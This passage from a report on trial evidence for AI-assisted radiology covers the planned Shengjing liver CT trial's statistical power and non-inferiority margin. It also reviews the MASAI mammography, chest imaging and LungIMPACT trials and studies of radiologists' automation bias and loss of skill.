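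A method can be measurably worse and still be non-inferior. *Development and validation of a sham AI model* describes a fake AI for finding brain aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on CT scans, which detected almost none of them. When radiologists used it, their sensitivity fell by 2.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 3.8, so the fall was very unlikely to be due to chance. But it was within the non-inferiority margin, and the researchers concluded that the sham had not compromised the radiologists' performance.

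The trial's conclusion therefore depends on the margin. The Shengjing team has committed to setting it in the statistical plan before enrolling anyone, which would prevent them from choosing a convenient one later, but the registration doesn't include its value.

Non-inferiority is a sensible goal when a new method has another advantage, such as saving work, but it is less obviously useful here because the AI adds a step to every reading. A hospital would have little reason to pay for software that is merely no worse than its current process. The trial will also test whether AI improves detection, diagnosis, treatment decisions and reporting speed. A clear gain in any of these would be more persuasive.

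### How many misses 40,000 patients would produce

The following calculation is this report's own and does not come from the registration. Suppose each group has 20,000 patients and radiologists without AI miss malignant lesions at the rate LiON revealed in the first trial, 1.45 per 1,000. The control group would then have about 29 misses. The table shows the result if the counts matched expectations, apart from rounding, and the chance that a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference.

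| True effect of AI | Misses with AI | Ratio to control (95% interval) | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 1.00 (0.60 to 1.67) | 5% |
| A quarter fewer misses | 22 | 0.76 (0.44 to 1.32) | About 17% |
| Half as many misses | 15 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.96) | About 60% |

If AI halved the misses, the effect would be barely distinguishable from chance, and a reduction of a quarter would usually be indistinguishable from it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial would need about 65,000 patients in total if AI halved the misses and about 300,000 if it cut them by a quarter.

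Even non-inferiority would be hard to show with a strict margin. If the margin were 20% in relative terms, the AI group could have no more than 19 misses against the control group's 29, so AI would have to prevent about a third of misses to qualify as "not worse". The team may prefer an absolute margin. One extra miss per 1,000 patients would be achievable, but it is looser than it sounds, because it would allow the miss rate to rise from 1.45 to 2.45 per 1,000, an increase of nearly 70%.

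Assigning whole days rather than individual patients makes the estimate less precise, because patients scanned on the same day share the same radiologists and department workload. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of patients per day and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are. At 175 patients a day, roughly the pace of the first trial, a $\rho$ of 0.001 gives a design effect of 1.17. The 40,000 patients would provide as much information as about 34,000 assigned individually. If $\rho$ were 0.005, the equivalent would be about 21,000.

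The starting rate is also uncertain. It includes only missed tumours that LiON flagged, so the true miss rate must be at least somewhat higher. More misses would make the trial more informative, but the extra ones would be tumours that LiON failed to flag, which the AI is least likely to help readers find. If the team relies on later diagnoses to find misses, the count could just as easily be lower.

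### MASAI, the largest completed comparison

The strongest completed trial of AI-assisted reading is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read each one.

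*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. They are a good measure of missed cancers because researchers can count them in both groups without relying on the AI. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, summarises the trial's two earlier papers, on cancer detection and workload.

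| | With AI | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44.2% less reading work and no increase in false alarms. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

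The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was just inside the 20% margin, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers. Non-inferiority is still useful, because a screening programme short of radiologists would gladly accept the same safety with a little over half the reading.

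AI added about 1.4 detections per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared before the next round. Some would have been found then, at a later stage, and some might never have caused harm. Cancers in this last group would also inflate the measured sensitivity, because they count as successes for screening.

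*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is more favourable. It notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but as Sánchez points out, none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

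The benefit may not extend to every screening programme. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes research there, led by Emily Ambinder at Johns Hopkins Medicine, in which AI did not significantly change cancer detection or the number of women called back.

### Trials of AI for chest X-rays and CT

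Randomised trials of chest imaging have had more mixed results. *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Hwang, Goo and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of 3,576 people who came to a Seoul emergency department with acute breathing problems. Trainee radiologists read their chest X-rays with or without commercial AI software. At least 30 days after each visit, the researchers checked the medical records to determine which patients had had acute chest disease.

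The trainees' sensitivity was 67.2% with AI and 66.0% without, and their false-positive rates were 19.3% with AI and 18.5% without. Neither difference was close to significant, although the confidence interval was wide enough to allow a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. This is discouraging because less experienced radiologists had gained most from AI in the reading tests.

A trial at the same hospital tested AI on chest CT, which is more like liver CT. Hwang, Lee and colleagues randomised 911 people who had scans as part of a health check-up in 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*).

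| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per scan | 187 seconds | 172 seconds |
| Scans with any reported nodule | 52.9% | 32.6% |
| Scans with a nodule needing closer attention | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| Follow-up scan recommended | 15.3% | 7.4% |

AI did not significantly change reading time, the trial's main outcome. Yee, in *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, reports two explanations from the researchers: the software may not have fitted well into the hospital's image system, and radiologists may examine AI results more carefully when a real patient's treatment depends on them. The second explanation would also apply to LiON, whose reported 27% time saving comes from a reading test.

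AI helped the radiologists find more nodules, but it also doubled the share of people advised to have another scan, adding one recommendation for about every 13 people scanned. Nobody in either group had a lung cancer diagnosis during a median follow-up of about seven months, and the trial was far too small to show whether AI catches more cancers. An earlier trial from the hospital had a more positive main result. It randomised people having chest X-rays at check-ups and found that AI improved the detection of nodules, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening*.

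LungIMPACT, the British trial of AI for chest X-rays, was much larger. It analysed 93,326 X-rays from five hospital groups and, as in the Shengjing plan, randomised by day and site. However, radiologists and reporting radiographers could see the AI's marks every day. The only difference was that, on half the days, the software also moved suspicious X-rays up the queue.

The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to diagnosis barely changed, from 46 days to 44. Waiting times for CT and treatment were also similar. Faster reporting made little difference because patients still had to wait for the other steps.

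The trial also shows what happened when the software and the report disagreed. This is the breakdown for the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer:

| Radiology report | AI result | Patients | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

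For 53 patients, nearly one in ten, the AI marked something and the reader could see the mark but still gave a normal report. A second look at disagreements, as in the first LiON trial, might help these patients, but it would not reach the 33 whom both the AI and the reader had cleared. Not all of these cases were mistakes, since some tumours may not have been visible and the AI may have marked something unrelated. The researchers knew of only a few definite errors by readers.

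A Chinese trial should soon give better evidence on AI-assisted CT. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to compare a real AI for finding brain aneurysms with a sham one that acts as a placebo, without telling doctors or patients which is in use. If doctors find more aneurysms only because software prompts them to look again, this should happen in both groups. CenterWatch's *IDEAL Study* gives a target of 6,450 patients and an estimated completion date of 31 December 2026.

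### What carries over to liver CT

The chest and breast trials show that hospitals can run large randomised trials of AI without disrupting care, and that better detection often leads to more follow-up. It is much harder to infer from them how large the benefit would be for abdominal scans. A mammogram reader looks for one disease in women who are mostly healthy, whereas a radiologist reading an abdominal scan checks many organs in a patient who may already have a cancer diagnosis. MASAI's fall in workload also came from replacing some second readings, which the Shengjing trial does not do.

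The interval-cancer rate also has no ready equivalent for patients with liver metastases, who have scans at irregular times and for many reasons. Researchers could count liver tumours diagnosed within a year of a scan reported as clear, but would then have to separate tumours that were visible on that scan from new ones.

The closest evidence on AI and liver metastases still comes from reading tests. In the Seoul study by Yoon and colleagues, the software alone found 71.0% of bowel-cancer metastases and 85.3% of those measuring at least 10 mm, but did poorly on those under 5 mm. It detected metastases no better than the radiologists did. But when they were looking only for suspicious lesions, using the software raised their sensitivity without lowering their specificity. This suggests that software can help radiologists without outperforming them, provided it finds tumours they miss and they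 accept its findings.

### When doctors rely on AI too much

Doctors can also believe software when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion with help from what they thought was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

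| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect in a hospital is probably smaller, since the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real software and no patient's care depended on the answers. But even very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

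For a cancer safety net, false reassurance is a greater danger than a wrong label. In *Automation bias in action*, ten British breast-screening readers had their eyes tracked as they assessed 60 cases, first without AI and six weeks later with it. With AI, their median sensitivity for the cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%. On the AI's false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The readers did not simply follow every mark, but they seem to have looked less effectively where there was none. The exact figures are uncertain because the AI missed only 14 cancers and everyone read without AI first.

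This could cancel out much of AI's benefit. Suppose the AI flags 80 of 100 hypothetical patients with cancer. Radiologists find 68 of those 80 without AI and 76 with it, a gain of eight. Without AI, they also find 14 of the 20 patients it misses, but if their sensitivity falls as it did in the eye-tracking study, they find only eight. The net gain is then two cancers instead of eight.

Other experiments found weaker effects. With the sham AI for brain aneurysms, radiologists abandoned only 44 of their 823 correct detections (5.3%). In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers read MRI scans on which AI raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way. In *Human–AI interaction in a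 cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from AI than from a colleague.

Radiologists in the Shengjing trial must save their own assessment before they see the AI's, so they can't skip part of the liver just because the software left it unmarked. They can still change a correct answer to a wrong one afterwards, as participants did in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, where they also gave an opinion before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

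Radiologists who expect help may still read less carefully, which could also have happened in the first trial. Over time, they might lose some of their skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Because the study compared two different periods, a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

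Loss of skill would be a particular problem for a trial that switches AI on and off by day, because the same radiologists work in both groups. If they became worse at reading without AI, the control group would have more misses and the AI would look better than it is. Learning from the AI's corrections would have the opposite effect. The team could check for loss of skill by tracking the quality of unaided readings during the trial. Comparing the assessments saved on AI days with first readings on control days would show whether radiologists are less careful when they expect help.
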